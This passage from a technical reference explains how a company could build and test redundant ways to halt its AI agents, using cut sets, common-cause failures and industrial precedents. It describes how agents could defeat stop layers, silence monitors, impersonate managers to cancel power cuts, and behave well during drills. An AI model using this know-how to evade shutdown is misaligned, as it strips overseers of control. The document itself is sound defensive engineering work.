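A cut set is a group of events that together defeat every layer. It is minimal if removing any event would let at least one layer work. For a system this small, an engineer can find the minimal cut sets by hand. D, M and L each appear in every row, so each is a cut set by itself, and she crosses them out. K defeats every layer except access and power, which fail through b and p, so {K, b, p} is a cut set. If the link works, every layer has to fail through its own fault, so {a, b, c, d, p} is another.

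Ostrey told its insurer that it had five independent ways to stop its agents. Any one of three events would defeat all five.

Those three are fairly easy to remove. If Ostrey can request a power cut by telephone, L drops out of the power row and is dangerous only together with p. If the night engineer can order a halt without the manager, two people have to fail. If the bank sends a separate alarm when payments are unusually high, two monitors have to miss the problem. After these changes, no single event on the list defeats every layer.

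The result also depends on what Ostrey wants to prevent. Revoking access and cutting the network can stop payments, but they don't end any process. If the unwanted event is that an agent is still running, only the agent program, cluster job and power layers count. In the original design, the minimal cut sets are then D, M, L, {K, p} and {a, c, p}. A company that claims it can fully halt its agents should use this shorter tree.

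### Shared equipment

Cloud customers often share equipment they never see. AWS manages permissions for all its commercial regions from a single control plane in Northern Virginia. Every region has a read-only copy that checks requests. According to AWS's *Global services*, most of the company's global services also have a control plane in one region and working copies around the world.

If an AWS region loses contact with Northern Virginia, it can keep applying the last access rules it received. This helps customers who want work to continue, but AWS warns that customers may be unable to remove permissions during such a disruption, which would make an agent harder to stop. Long-term keys can keep working indefinitely, and programs can request new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours.

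Late on October 19, 2025, a software fault in Northern Virginia emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the following times, all Pacific:

| Function | Trouble began | Trouble ended |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators' sign-in | 11:51 p.m. | 1:25 a.m. |
| Issuing temporary credentials | 11:51 p.m. | 1:19 a.m., then again from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. |
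| Support cases | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. |
| Changing the state of virtual machines | Gradually after 11:48 p.m. | By 5:28 a.m. |

Permission changes may have failed too. A status message quoted in *AWS DNS error hits DynamoDB, causing problems for multiple services and customers* (Sayer, 2025) listed "IAM updates" (changes to identities and permissions) among the features at risk.

Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, so agents on them could have kept working. AWS needs a current lease on a physical server before it can change the state of the virtual machines there, which includes stopping them. The leases began to run out during the outage. When the database returned, so many needed renewal at once that the system managing them stopped making progress, and AWS's engineers had no established procedure for that. An operator relying on AWS's stop command might have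 waited up to 5 hours and 40 minutes. An engineer who could log in to a virtual machine could probably still have killed the agents' processes on it.

Two systems that don't depend on each other can still fail together if both depend on a third. AWS's *Appendix A* describes the service that issues temporary credentials as separate from the permission system and not dependent on that system's control plane. But in October, sign-in and temporary credentials failed in the same minute because both needed DynamoDB.

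AWS recommends creating an emergency administrator account in advance, with all its permissions attached, and locking its password and keys in a vault. Creating the account or adding permissions during a failure would require the control plane that had failed. Ostrey's emergency account should be able to end jobs and close connections directly, since changing other accounts' permissions may be impossible. The keys are as important as the password, which might not have worked at the sign-in page in October.

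Rogers, the Canadian telecommunications company, had a similar problem on a larger scale on July 8, 2022. Its staff deleted a filter during an upgrade, and a flood of routing data crashed the core of its network within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment relied on the same core. The operations center had no backup link from another company, and most staff used Rogers phones and internet connections.

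Staff took 2 hours and 7 minutes to reach the operations center. Rogers began sending SIM cards from other carriers to remote sites nearly five hours after the outage began. The company took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because engineers couldn't initially read the failed routers' error logs. A table like Ostrey's would have listed the same network under the command path, the staff's communications and the information they needed to make decisions. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its incident teams backup phones from other carriers.

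### Shared people

Every column of Ostrey's table contains the same manager. If she is on a plane, or sees the alarm and decides to wait, it doesn't matter whether the equipment works. On-call staff at OpenAI made such a decision on June 27, when they advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary.

OpenAI is developing automatic termination for unanswered alerts, but that wouldn't have helped because the staff did respond. OpenAI's newer rule of pausing when in doubt would have been more useful. The company also plans to specify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify others or approve a restart. This should prevent arguments about authority, but if one person has to approve every stop, that person's absence still disables every layer.

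A second approver helps if either person can order a halt alone. If both have to agree, the absence of either prevents a halt, and Ostrey is worse off than with one approver.

Two people who can act separately may still make the same mistake, because they look at the same faulty dashboard or have the same reason to hesitate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization can keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. If nobody at Ostrey remembers how to file a customs form by hand, all its managers will be tempted to delay a halt. Keeping a few clerks in practice could raise the chance of a halt more than adding a third manager would.

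The people who carry out the order can be a shared dependency too. On a Sunday night, one engineer may have to run the stop script, revoke tokens and telephone two data centers. That engineer has to work through the layers one at a time, while on a weekday several teams could handle them at once.

### When one layer gets in another's way

An operator can disable one layer by using another. If Ostrey's engineers cut the network at both data centers before ending the jobs, they may also cut the management link and so cause event K themselves. That would disable the agent program and cluster job layers, so three failures would be enough to defeat all five layers, instead of five. The agents could keep paying if the cut missed one route to the bank, the payment server accepted revoked tokens, and a data center opened the wrong breakers.

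The order of use matters, so Ostrey has to check each pair of layers in both orders. Five layers give 20 ordered pairs, and for each one the engineers ask whether the second layer still works after they have used the first. Cutting the network can block the command to end jobs, and revoking a shared administrator credential can lock the engineers out of the scheduler. Ending jobs first doesn't interfere with either step. Ostrey uses the answers to choose a safe order and find where it needs an out-of-band path.

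A layer that partly works can also prevent its backup from taking over. During the Rogers outage, the core network failed but the radio masts still worked, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and didn't automatically switch to another carrier for emergency calls. AWS had a similar problem during the October outage, after its support service had successfully moved to another region. The service was designed to bypass the account-checking system if it didn't respond, but that system responded with invalid data, and customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

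Ostrey's backup should therefore start if nobody has confirmed success by a set time. If the backup waits for an error message, a scheduler that accepts the order but does nothing could delay it indefinitely.

### When the emergency has already damaged the layers

Ostrey may need to halt its AI system because an agent, or an intruder using one, has obtained an administrator's password. If that password also opens the scheduler, the firewall and the login system, the breach that made the halt necessary may also have disabled several layers before anyone gives the order.

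Ordinary reliability figures miss this connection. If the stop script fails in one drill out of 100, the result describes its performance when nothing else is wrong. The insurer needs a different probability:

P(layer fails | Ostrey needs a halt)

The vertical bar means "given that". If Ostrey needs the halt because of a mistake in a customs form, drills are probably a good guide to whether the layer will work. But if someone has taken over the scheduler, the layer may be almost certain to fail, even if it worked well in drills.

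An adversary can also cause failures deliberately, which breaks the assumption that they happen by chance. A circuit breaker sticks for reasons unrelated to the agents' goals, but an agent that wants to keep running can look for the weakest layer and attack it. It can also try repeatedly, so a method that rarely works may eventually succeed. OpenAI warns that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration even if everything else is set up perfectly.

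Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities can be misleading even if the layers share no equipment or staff. An adversary that has defeated one layer is likely to be more capable than average, so the next layer is more likely to fail too.

Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to the response. He recommends that operators install automatic circuit breakers in advance to handle accidents, because breaking the connections that sustain the harmful process should stop it. He recommends planned escalation for adversarial cases, but acknowledges that the two kinds can overlap. They appear to have overlapped in the July incident, because the agents controlled systems that responders needed but apparently didn't resist being stopped.

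Ostrey can plan for an adversary without inventing a probability. It assumes that the agents have gained a particular kind of access, crosses out every item in the table they could control, and looks for a layer that still works. If they control the login system, they could interfere with the first four layers and the data center portals. Ostrey could still have the power cut if it had arranged to request this by telephone, provided that the phones don't use the same login. The bank's alarm would also matter, because the agents might be able to silence Ostrey's own monitor.

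The remaining weak point would be the people on the telephone. Gruetzemacher describes security research that aims to leave even a very capable system with only those methods that have a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. An agent might call Northfield, claim to be Ostrey's manager and cancel the power cut. Northfield's staff should therefore call back on the agreed number before cancelling a power cut as well as before making one.

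### What would show that controls are independent?

OpenAI recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to get around all of them at once. Ostrey can easily check whether its controls are multiple and overlapping by counting its layers and seeing which ones would stop the same payment. It can't fully show that two layers are independent, because it would have to rule out every possible cause that could disable both, and it can never search them all.

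It can still collect useful evidence:

| Evidence | Supports independence if | Refutes it if |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency table, checked by someone who runs neither layer | The layers share nothing important | One login, link or person can disable both |
| Deliberately switching off one layer's login or link | The other layer still works | Both layers stop working |
| Attack exercise | Testers who control one layer can't disable the other | Control of one gives control of the other |
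| Past incidents | One layer failed and the other worked | One cause disabled both |

A single clear result in the last column refutes a general claim that the layers are independent. Results in the middle column support the claim only for the causes examined. Ostrey should therefore list those causes, for example by stating that the power layer still works if the login system fails or an intruder controls it.

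The October outage shows that a false claim of independence can look convincing. AWS ran three copies of its DNS update program in three separate zones, "redundantly and fully independently". One copy was unusually slow and replaced a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during routine clean-up. This removed every address for the database and left the records in a state that no copy could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. The copies were in different places but followed the same design and changed the same records. A dependency table that listed only buildings, power and networks would not have shown this shared dependency.

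Separate pieces of equipment can also fail together because of how people maintain them. Rogers decided to give its wireless and wired services separate network cores. Xona Partners expect this to prevent a simultaneous outage, provided that staff don't make upgrades with the same harmful effect to both cores at once. Rogers has also considered letting each core serve as a backup for the other, but it would need to test this arrangement because a fault could spread through the connection between them.

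OpenAI also calls its two new layers of network isolation independent. An exercise would be good evidence for that if testers fully controlled the sandbox layer and still couldn't change the cluster's rules.

Layers can also lose their independence after passing a test. OpenAI warns that seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a security gap, and recommends that operators continuously use AI agents to attack their own defenses. These agents may be good at finding weaknesses that similar models would exploit, but they could miss others, so human testers remain useful.

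The sixth phase of Rogers' seven-phase upgrade caused the outage. Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier phases went well, its risk algorithm downgraded the sixth to low risk, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior managers. Ostrey should update its table whenever it changes a login, a network link or the on-call schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong for years.

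## Calculating how much redundancy is enough

Ostrey's requirement allows at most one failed halt in 100. The dependency table shows which causes could disable several layers together, but the company also needs to know how much those causes matter. Suppose each layer has the following chance of failing to stop the agents' payments in time:

| Layer | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Agent program | 0.2 |
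| Access | 0.1 |
| Cluster jobs | 0.1 |
| Network | 0.1 |
| Power | 0.05 |

These figures are invented, and a real operator would have to get its own from tests. They apply to a setup where Ostrey can now request a power cut by telephone, so the power layer no longer needs the login system.

The figure for power covers both data centers, because agents keep running if either site fails to cut their power. Although extra layers make a halt more reliable, extra sites make it less reliable because every site has to cut power. If each site fails 2.5 percent of the time, at least one of the two fails about 5 percent of the time. With ten such sites, the figure would be 22 percent.

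### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 400

If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail is the product of their probabilities:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times better than Ostrey needs. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one shared cause disables the four software layers, meaning every layer except power. The login system might lock out the administrators while still renewing the agents' tokens. Power is then the only layer left, and it fails once in 20 times. In the other 95 percent of cases, the layers fail independently as before:

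0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0025

The overall probability of failure is about 1 in 398, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A sixth layer that depends on the same login barely helps. If Ostrey added another stop script with a failure probability of 0.1, the overall probability would only fall to about 1 in 400.

A second physical way to cut the power helps much more. Ostrey could fit a relay at each site that opens the main breakers feeding its racks when an engineer sends a coded text message. If the relays fail 5 percent of the time, independently of everything else, the overall chance of failure falls to about 1 in 8,000.

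Only the agent program, cluster jobs and power count toward a full halt. With one physical path, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0035, or about 1 in 290.

All these results assume that every layer can be tried before the deadline. Ostrey's time to halt is 58 minutes when data center staff open the breakers by hand. If the engineers waited three minutes before calling the data center to see whether the software layers worked, this path would always miss the 60-minute limit. They should call immediately, so that a technician can walk to the racks while they try the other layers.

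### If the agents already control the software layers

If Ostrey's agents took over the control plane, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and used it to keep running, all four software layers could fail together, leaving Ostrey with only its physical paths. One physical path fails once in 20 times, and two independent paths both fail once in 400.

The two physical paths may share a cause as well. The technician and the relays may both miss a rack that Ostrey forgot to put on its list, for instance. Suppose a fifth of each path's failures come from shared causes. Both paths then fail together with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and each fails by itself with probability 0.04:

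0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0116

That is 1 in 86, which misses the target.

| Ostrey's arrangement | Software layers not under attack | Agents control all four software layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20 |
| With another software layer | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20 |
| With a second, independent physical path | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 400 |
| With a second physical path that shares a fifth of its failures | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 86 |

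Keeping the rack list correct would do more for Ostrey than a third path that used the same list.

### The beta factor

Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, written β. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and describe it as perhaps the most widely used of its kind:

β = rate of common-cause failures ÷ rate of all failures

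Consider two identical relays, either of which can open the breakers. Each occasionally develops a hidden fault that nobody notices until the next test. If λ is the number of such faults per relay per year and T is the number of years between tests, the average probability that both fail on demand is approximately:

[(1 − β)λT]² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

The part in brackets covers separate failures, and the rest covers shared ones. Suppose each relay develops a hidden fault once in ten years and Ostrey tests both every year, so that λT is 0.1. A single relay is then out of order 5 percent of the time. With no shared causes, both are out of order at once about 1/300 of the time. This is more than 0.05 × 0.05, or 1/400, because each relay is most likely to be broken just before the yearly test. With a β of 10 percent, the fraction rises to 0.0027 + 0.005 = 0.0077, or about 1/130, and shared causes account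 for about two-thirds of it.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets β, the share of failures that hit redundant parts together, with a checklist of 37 questions. The result is 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic that makes decisions and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for the devices that act, such as valves. Field experience suggests higher values. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests 11 to 20 percent for equipment that an industry handbook had put at 5 to 7 percent, and 12 percent instead of 5 for shutdown valves. Results varied widely, and some installations recorded no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so an average may be a poor guide to a particular site.

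The beta factor suits Ostrey's relays better than its software layers, because the model was designed for identical parts with equal failure rates. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a version for different parts that uses an average rate, but warn that it can give unrealistic results unless the rates are similar. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every part, so adding a third identical relay would leave the 0.005 unchanged.

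When an operator knows of a particular shared cause, such as a single login, giving that cause its own probability is clearer, as in the 1 in 400 calculation. The 5 percent used there accounts for about a third of all access layer failures. That share is far above the usual range for industrial equipment, but it is reasonable for layers that all need the same login.

There is no typical β for a layer under attack, because Ostrey cannot use records of valves that stuck through wear to estimate how often someone would succeed in jamming one deliberately. The calculation in which only Ostrey's physical paths still work is a better guide for an attack.

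### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Ostrey might hope to make its software layers more diverse by having different people write them. N-version programming applies this idea to a single program: several teams write it from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Cost has mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

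The best-known test of the idea dates from 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

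Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test only about 126 times. The difference was far too large to be chance, so the researchers rejected the assumption of independence.

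Programmers had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and shared faults occurred across both universities.

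The experiment used students and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. They conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

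If Ostrey asked three teams, or three language models, to write a stop script, they might all take "Terminating" to mean that a Pod had stopped. They would also all miss the two o'clock batch if the specification left it out. Three scripts would still protect against some individual slips, such as one team searching for the wrong label. But Ostrey shouldn't multiply the scripts' failure probabilities, and it should prioritize a second physical path over a second script.

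### The reactor breakers at Salem

The automatic shutdown failed at Salem 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, on February 22, 1983, and again three days later. The reactor had two breakers in series, and opening either one would have cut the power that held up the control rods, letting them drop into the core and stop the reaction. *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the failures.

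On February 22 the reactor was starting up, at 20 percent power, when the water level in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but both breakers stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down manually about three seconds later. They were responding to the falling water level, and nobody realized that the automatic shutdown had failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice* reports that control room indications and computer data showed the failure, but staff missed it and restarted the plant. On February 25, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again, and operators shut the reactor down manually after 25 seconds. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at that time.

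Each breaker had two devices that could open it. One opened the breaker when its electrical signal stopped, and the other, a shunt coil, opened it when current flowed through the coil. The automatic system used only the first device, whose latch had jammed in both breakers. The manual control worked because it used both devices. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

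The NRC's model gives one automatic breaker train a failure probability of 0.0015, and gives the other a failure probability of 0.19 if the first has failed. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.0015 × 0.19, or about 1 in 3,500. If the trains failed independently, it would be 0.0015 × 0.0015, or about 1 in 440,000. Even the model's figure, which allows for shared causes, made two double failures in four days look extremely unlikely, but the second happened because the fault that caused the first had not been found.

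Plants changed the automatic system so that it also used the shunt coils. Some people also wanted reactors like Salem's to have a separate shutdown system of a different design. According to NRC notes of a 1983 review meeting, W. Kerr asked how this would fix a failure that the agency itself had attributed to poor maintenance and management. His question was fair, since the same staff might neglect both systems. Still, the manual shutdown worked despite the poor maintenance because the two devices were different.

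If Ostrey's relays and the technician both acted on the same breakers, they would share a weakness like Salem's, because one jammed breaker would defeat both. The relays should therefore open the main breakers, and the technician should open the breakers at the racks. After any halt, Ostrey needs to check which layers worked, because a backup that works quickly can hide the failure of the layer before it.

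### Rules for reactors, chemical plants and rockets

The NRC adopted its rule on failed automatic shutdowns, 10 CFR 50.62, in 1984. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* argues that the rule came too late, because other measures had already reduced the hazard. The regulator had raised concerns in the mid-1960s, and the industry had resisted.

eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram* gives the current text. Every pressurized water reactor must have equipment, diverse from the normal shutdown system, that starts the emergency supply of cooling water and stops the turbine. Only those made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox must also have a diverse way to cut power to the control rods. Salem's reactor is a Westinghouse design, so the rule does not require one there. Boiling water reactors must have a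 diverse way to insert the rods and a system that can inject boron, which stops the reaction by a different physical principle.

The rule requires the key equipment to be diverse and independent "from sensor output to the final actuation device", but it sets no failure probability. This requirement is a useful model for AI because an inspector can follow the path and look for shared parts. But the path starts after the sensors, so both systems may rely on the same measurements. A rule for AI should include the monitors, since agents may be able to falsify what a monitor reads.

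Chemical plants give safety credit only to safeguards that meet certain criteria. According to Primatech, a consultancy, an independent protection layer must be effective, independent and auditable. To be independent, it must work regardless of the event that started the emergency. If Ostrey's emergency starts with agents taking over the scheduler, any layer that uses the scheduler gets no credit.

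IEC 61511, the standard for these plants, is also strict about the ordinary control system that keeps a plant running. According to Kenexis, another consultancy, an operator may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from this system and may count it at most twice in one accident scenario. Kenexis adds that a standby controller, which takes over if the main one fails, does not count as redundancy. *Functional safety*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, explains that companies normally design such systems to maximize production, and that their failure can often lead to accidents.

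Ostrey's scheduler is a system of this kind, since its normal job includes restarting whatever stops. If Ostrey gave all the layers behind its login a single credit of ten, meaning a combined failure probability of 0.1, and kept 0.05 for power, the chance that these layers and the power cutoff all fail would be 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. This estimate is cautious and requires no guess about the shared cause. An AI standard could adopt the cap directly.

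A flight termination system stops a rocket that strays towards people, often by destroying it. Under the US rule in Code of Federal Regulations (2011), this system and the command control system that sends it the order must each have a predicted reliability of 0.999, at 95 percent confidence. If each just meets that figure and both have to work, about one termination in 500 will fail. The version of the rule on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces regulations, counts power, communications and air conditioning as part of the command system if it needs them to work reliably. Ostrey should likewise count its telephones and login system.

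Newer US rules are more flexible. FAA (2020), the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for commercial launches, replaced many detailed instructions with performance goals. Agency guidance in Federal Register (2025) bases the standard on the number of casualties expected if a vehicle failed. Above 0.01 expected casualties, the operator needs a "highly reliable" safety system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, it may use one of "reduced reliability". Scaling the requirement to the possible harm makes sense for AI too, because a model trained to break into computers needs a more reliable halt than an agent that pays port fees.

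The 0.999 figure is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can predict how often a relay or radio fails in known conditions, but they have no comparable data for agents that look for weaknesses. An AI rule could set a number for accidental failures. For attacks, it could require that at least one layer still works after the agents have taken control of a stated list of systems.

### False alarms and voting

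Each automatic way to stop the agents adds a chance of stopping them by mistake. Knight and Leveson note that extra parts can also make things worse because there are more of them to fail. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2009), from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that also produced the beta-factor study, therefore calculates lost production as well as the chance that a safety system fails to act.

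Suppose Ostrey has three monitors that can order a halt without a person. Each misses one real emergency in 20 and raises a false alarm on one day in 100. If both kinds of error are independent, the results depend heavily on how many monitors have to agree:

| Ostrey halts if | Emergencies missed | Spurious halts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Its only monitor raises an alarm | 1 in 20 | 3.7 |
| Any one of three does | 1 in 8,000 | 10.8 |
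| Any two of three do | 1 in 138 | 0.1 |
| All three do | 1 in 7 | Almost none |

Two-of-three voting misses far fewer emergencies than a single monitor and causes far fewer spurious halts. If a spurious halt costs Ostrey $20,000 in late forms and overtime, voting saves about $215,000 a year compared with halting on any single alarm. Voting also misses slightly more emergencies than halting on any alarm does. With two real emergencies a year and a loss of $600,000 for each one missed, those extra misses cost about $8,600 a year. Halting on any alarm would be better if a missed emergency cost more than about $15 million.

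Shared causes of missed emergencies reduce the difference between the two rules. Suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses come from something that affects all three, such as a missing data feed. Halting on any one alarm then misses about 1 emergency in 99, and two-of-three voting misses about 1 in 68. The beta-factor model shows the same effect for equipment, because its term for shared failures is the same under either rule. False alarms can also have shared causes. If unusual activity on a busy Monday before a holiday triggers all three monitors, voting won't prevent a halt.

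Voting also makes every alarm pass through the program that counts the votes. If that program fails, three working monitors are useless, so Ostrey should treat a silent vote counter as an alarm. It also helps to respond safely when monitors disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. At Ostrey, one alarm could pause payments for a few minutes, which would do little harm, while ending the jobs would need two alarms or a person's order.

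Extra stop paths also give attackers more targets. If each remotely accessible path had a 2 percent chance of being broken into during a year, five such paths would give about a 10 percent chance that at least one was. An intruder could shut down Ostrey's business or threaten to do so unless Ostrey paid. A competitor could also cause a shutdown by phoning Northfield with a false request, if the staff there skipped the agreed callback.

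Ostrey can limit the damage by making each path able only to stop the agents. The text message should open the breakers but never close them, and the relays should have no connection to Ostrey's network. A stolen code could then cause an expensive outage, but it would not give anyone control of the agents.

### A minimum for Ostrey

The following minimum is this reference's own judgment, and no standard prescribes it. Ostrey should have:

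- two alarms that its agents cannot switch off, for example one at the bank and one at an outside accounting firm with its own view of the account
- two people on duty, either of whom can order a halt alone, and a timer that orders one if nobody rejects an alarm within 15 minutes
- the four software layers it already has, with tokens that expire
- two physical ways to cut the power at each site, neither of which needs Ostrey's login system or network: relays on the main breakers, and a technician at the rack breakers

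The timer should trigger the software layers first and the relays only if agents are still running three minutes later, so that a false alarm rarely cuts the power. The halt would take 39 minutes, even on a Sunday night, including ten for detection, one for the relays and ten for confirmation.

Ostrey's allowance of one failure in 100 has to cover the whole sequence. A sensible division is 0.0025 for missed alarms, 0.0025 for decisions that come too late or go wrong, and 0.005 for the stop layers. The alarms will exceed their share if each misses one emergency in 20, as the monitors in the voting example did. If each misses one in 100 and they share a fifth of their misses, both will miss about one in 480, which is within their share. A simple alarm on total payments could plausibly miss as few as one in 100.

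The number of physical paths Ostrey needs depends on how often its agents will control the software layers when Ostrey has to halt them. For a full halt, one physical path keeps the layers within their allowance only if agents control the software layers in fewer than about one emergency in 30. With two paths that share a fifth of their failures, agents could control them in nearly two emergencies in five. Nobody at Ostrey can know the true proportion, and one in 30 leaves too little margin for such an uncertain figure, so the second path is worth its cost. A third would add little unless Ostrey first removed the causes of failure that the other two share.

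This minimum suits a company whose agents can lose $10,000 a minute. If a failed halt could ruin Ostrey, so that it needed halts to fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts, the alarms alone would fail too often to meet that target. Ostrey would then do better to have the bank lower its payment limit than to add more ways of cutting the power.

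## Testing the halt and confirming that it worked

The failure probabilities behind Ostrey's minimum are invented. To replace them with real ones, the company has to halt its agents repeatedly, under conditions increasingly close to an emergency, and count the failures.

### Four stages of testing

Ostrey should test layers individually before testing them together with the staff. If a full drill runs late and nobody has timed the stop script by itself, the engineers can't tell whether the script or the staff were slow.

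| Stage | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone | Time from the order to the last agent's last action, agents left, unrelated work lost | An agent survives or restarts, or the layer takes longer than planned |
| Each layer with the others disabled | The same, plus every system and person the layer relied on | The layer needs something that belongs to a disabled layer |
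| Full halt without the normal login system or network | The whole time to halt, at both data centers | More than 60 minutes, any use of the normal login, or no confirmation from one site |
| Unannounced drill | Time until someone notices, and time until someone orders the halt | Any of the above, or someone dismisses a genuine alarm |

The access and network layers don't end any process, so for them the engineers record the last payment that gets through.

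Ostrey can run most single-layer tests at night on a few agents that pay fees into a test account. Occasionally it has to test each layer on all 300 agents, because a forgotten Deployment may exist only in the real system. It has to test power at one data center at a time so the other can keep the customer chat running. After each test, the engineers should keep watching until the two o'clock batch is due, because the halt has failed if the agents resume at 2 a.m.

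Testing a layer with the others disabled reveals any unnoticed help it had in earlier tests. For example, a firewall test may have passed only because a colleague was ending the jobs at the same time.

In the full-halt test, the testers should lock the administrators out of the login system while letting the agents continue to renew their tokens. The engineers then have only the telephone, the relays, the emergency account and whatever they have on paper. If the testers switched the login system off instead, the agents' tokens would expire and the payments would stop on their own, so Ostrey could pass with several layers broken.

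Announced tests are poor evidence of how well staff would detect a problem and decide what to do, because everyone is waiting for the alarm. In an unannounced drill, someone feeds odd payments into the monitors at three on a Sunday morning, and the engineer on duty doesn't know they are fake. One person at each data center should know about the drill and be able to call it off. Ostrey has to decide beforehand how far the drill will go. If the technician walks to the racks and reads out the breaker numbers without opening the breakers, the drill tests every part of that path except the breakers themselves.

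### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a halt fails with probability p each time. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually look for the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent, because a higher p would make such a clean record even less likely. This value is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

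| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is a little too high for the shortest runs, so the first two rows use the exact formula. If a company has halted its agents every month for a year without a failure, its halt could still fail one time in five.

Showing that a halt meets Ostrey's limit of one failure in 100 takes about 300 tests without a failure. At four full halts a year, that would take 75 years, and showing that it meets a limit of one in 1,000 would take 750 years. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for Ostrey's limit from 300 to about 475. Ending 300 agents in one drill counts as one test, because the same script and the same people ended them all.

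Individual layers are easier to test than the whole halt, because each can have a higher failure rate. By the same rule, Ostrey needs 15 clean tests to support its failure rate of 0.2 for the agent program, 30 each for access, cluster jobs and network, and 60 for power. It can run most of these 165 tests at night. But testing layers separately doesn't show how often they fail together. Ostrey assumed that one shared cause disables the four software layers in 5 percent of emergencies, and it would need about 60 more tests, each using all four layers at once, to support that figure.

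The bounds hold only for emergencies like the ones tested. Three hundred tests on quiet weeknights are little help in predicting whether the halt would work on a Sunday when one engineer is on duty and half the network is down.

They don't hold at all for an adversary that adapts, because p is then no longer fixed. An agent that wanted to keep running could cooperate in every drill and resist later. It might do this even without planning to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that got into three organizations' real systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. One model recognized that its target was real and continued, another suspected this but convinced itself otherwise, and a third stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Still, a model's behavior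 can depend on whether it thinks a situation is real, so agents that recognize a drill may not act as they would in an emergency.

Ostrey should therefore keep attack exercises out of the count. It can instead report what access the testers had in each exercise, what they tried and whether anything kept running.

### How a working halt stops working

A halt can fail months after its last successful test even if nobody has changed the stop layers. For example, a new invoicing service might start agents without labels, or the emergency account's password might expire. Someone might add a second route to the bank, or the technician who knew which racks were Ostrey's might leave Northfield. These changes cause no trouble in normal operation, so nobody notices them.

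Suppose a change of this kind disables the stop script once every two years on average, and only a test reveals it. With λ faults of this kind per year and T years between tests, the average chance that one is present is:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λT

When tests are frequent, this is about λT ÷ 2. With λ at 0.5, the interval makes a large difference:

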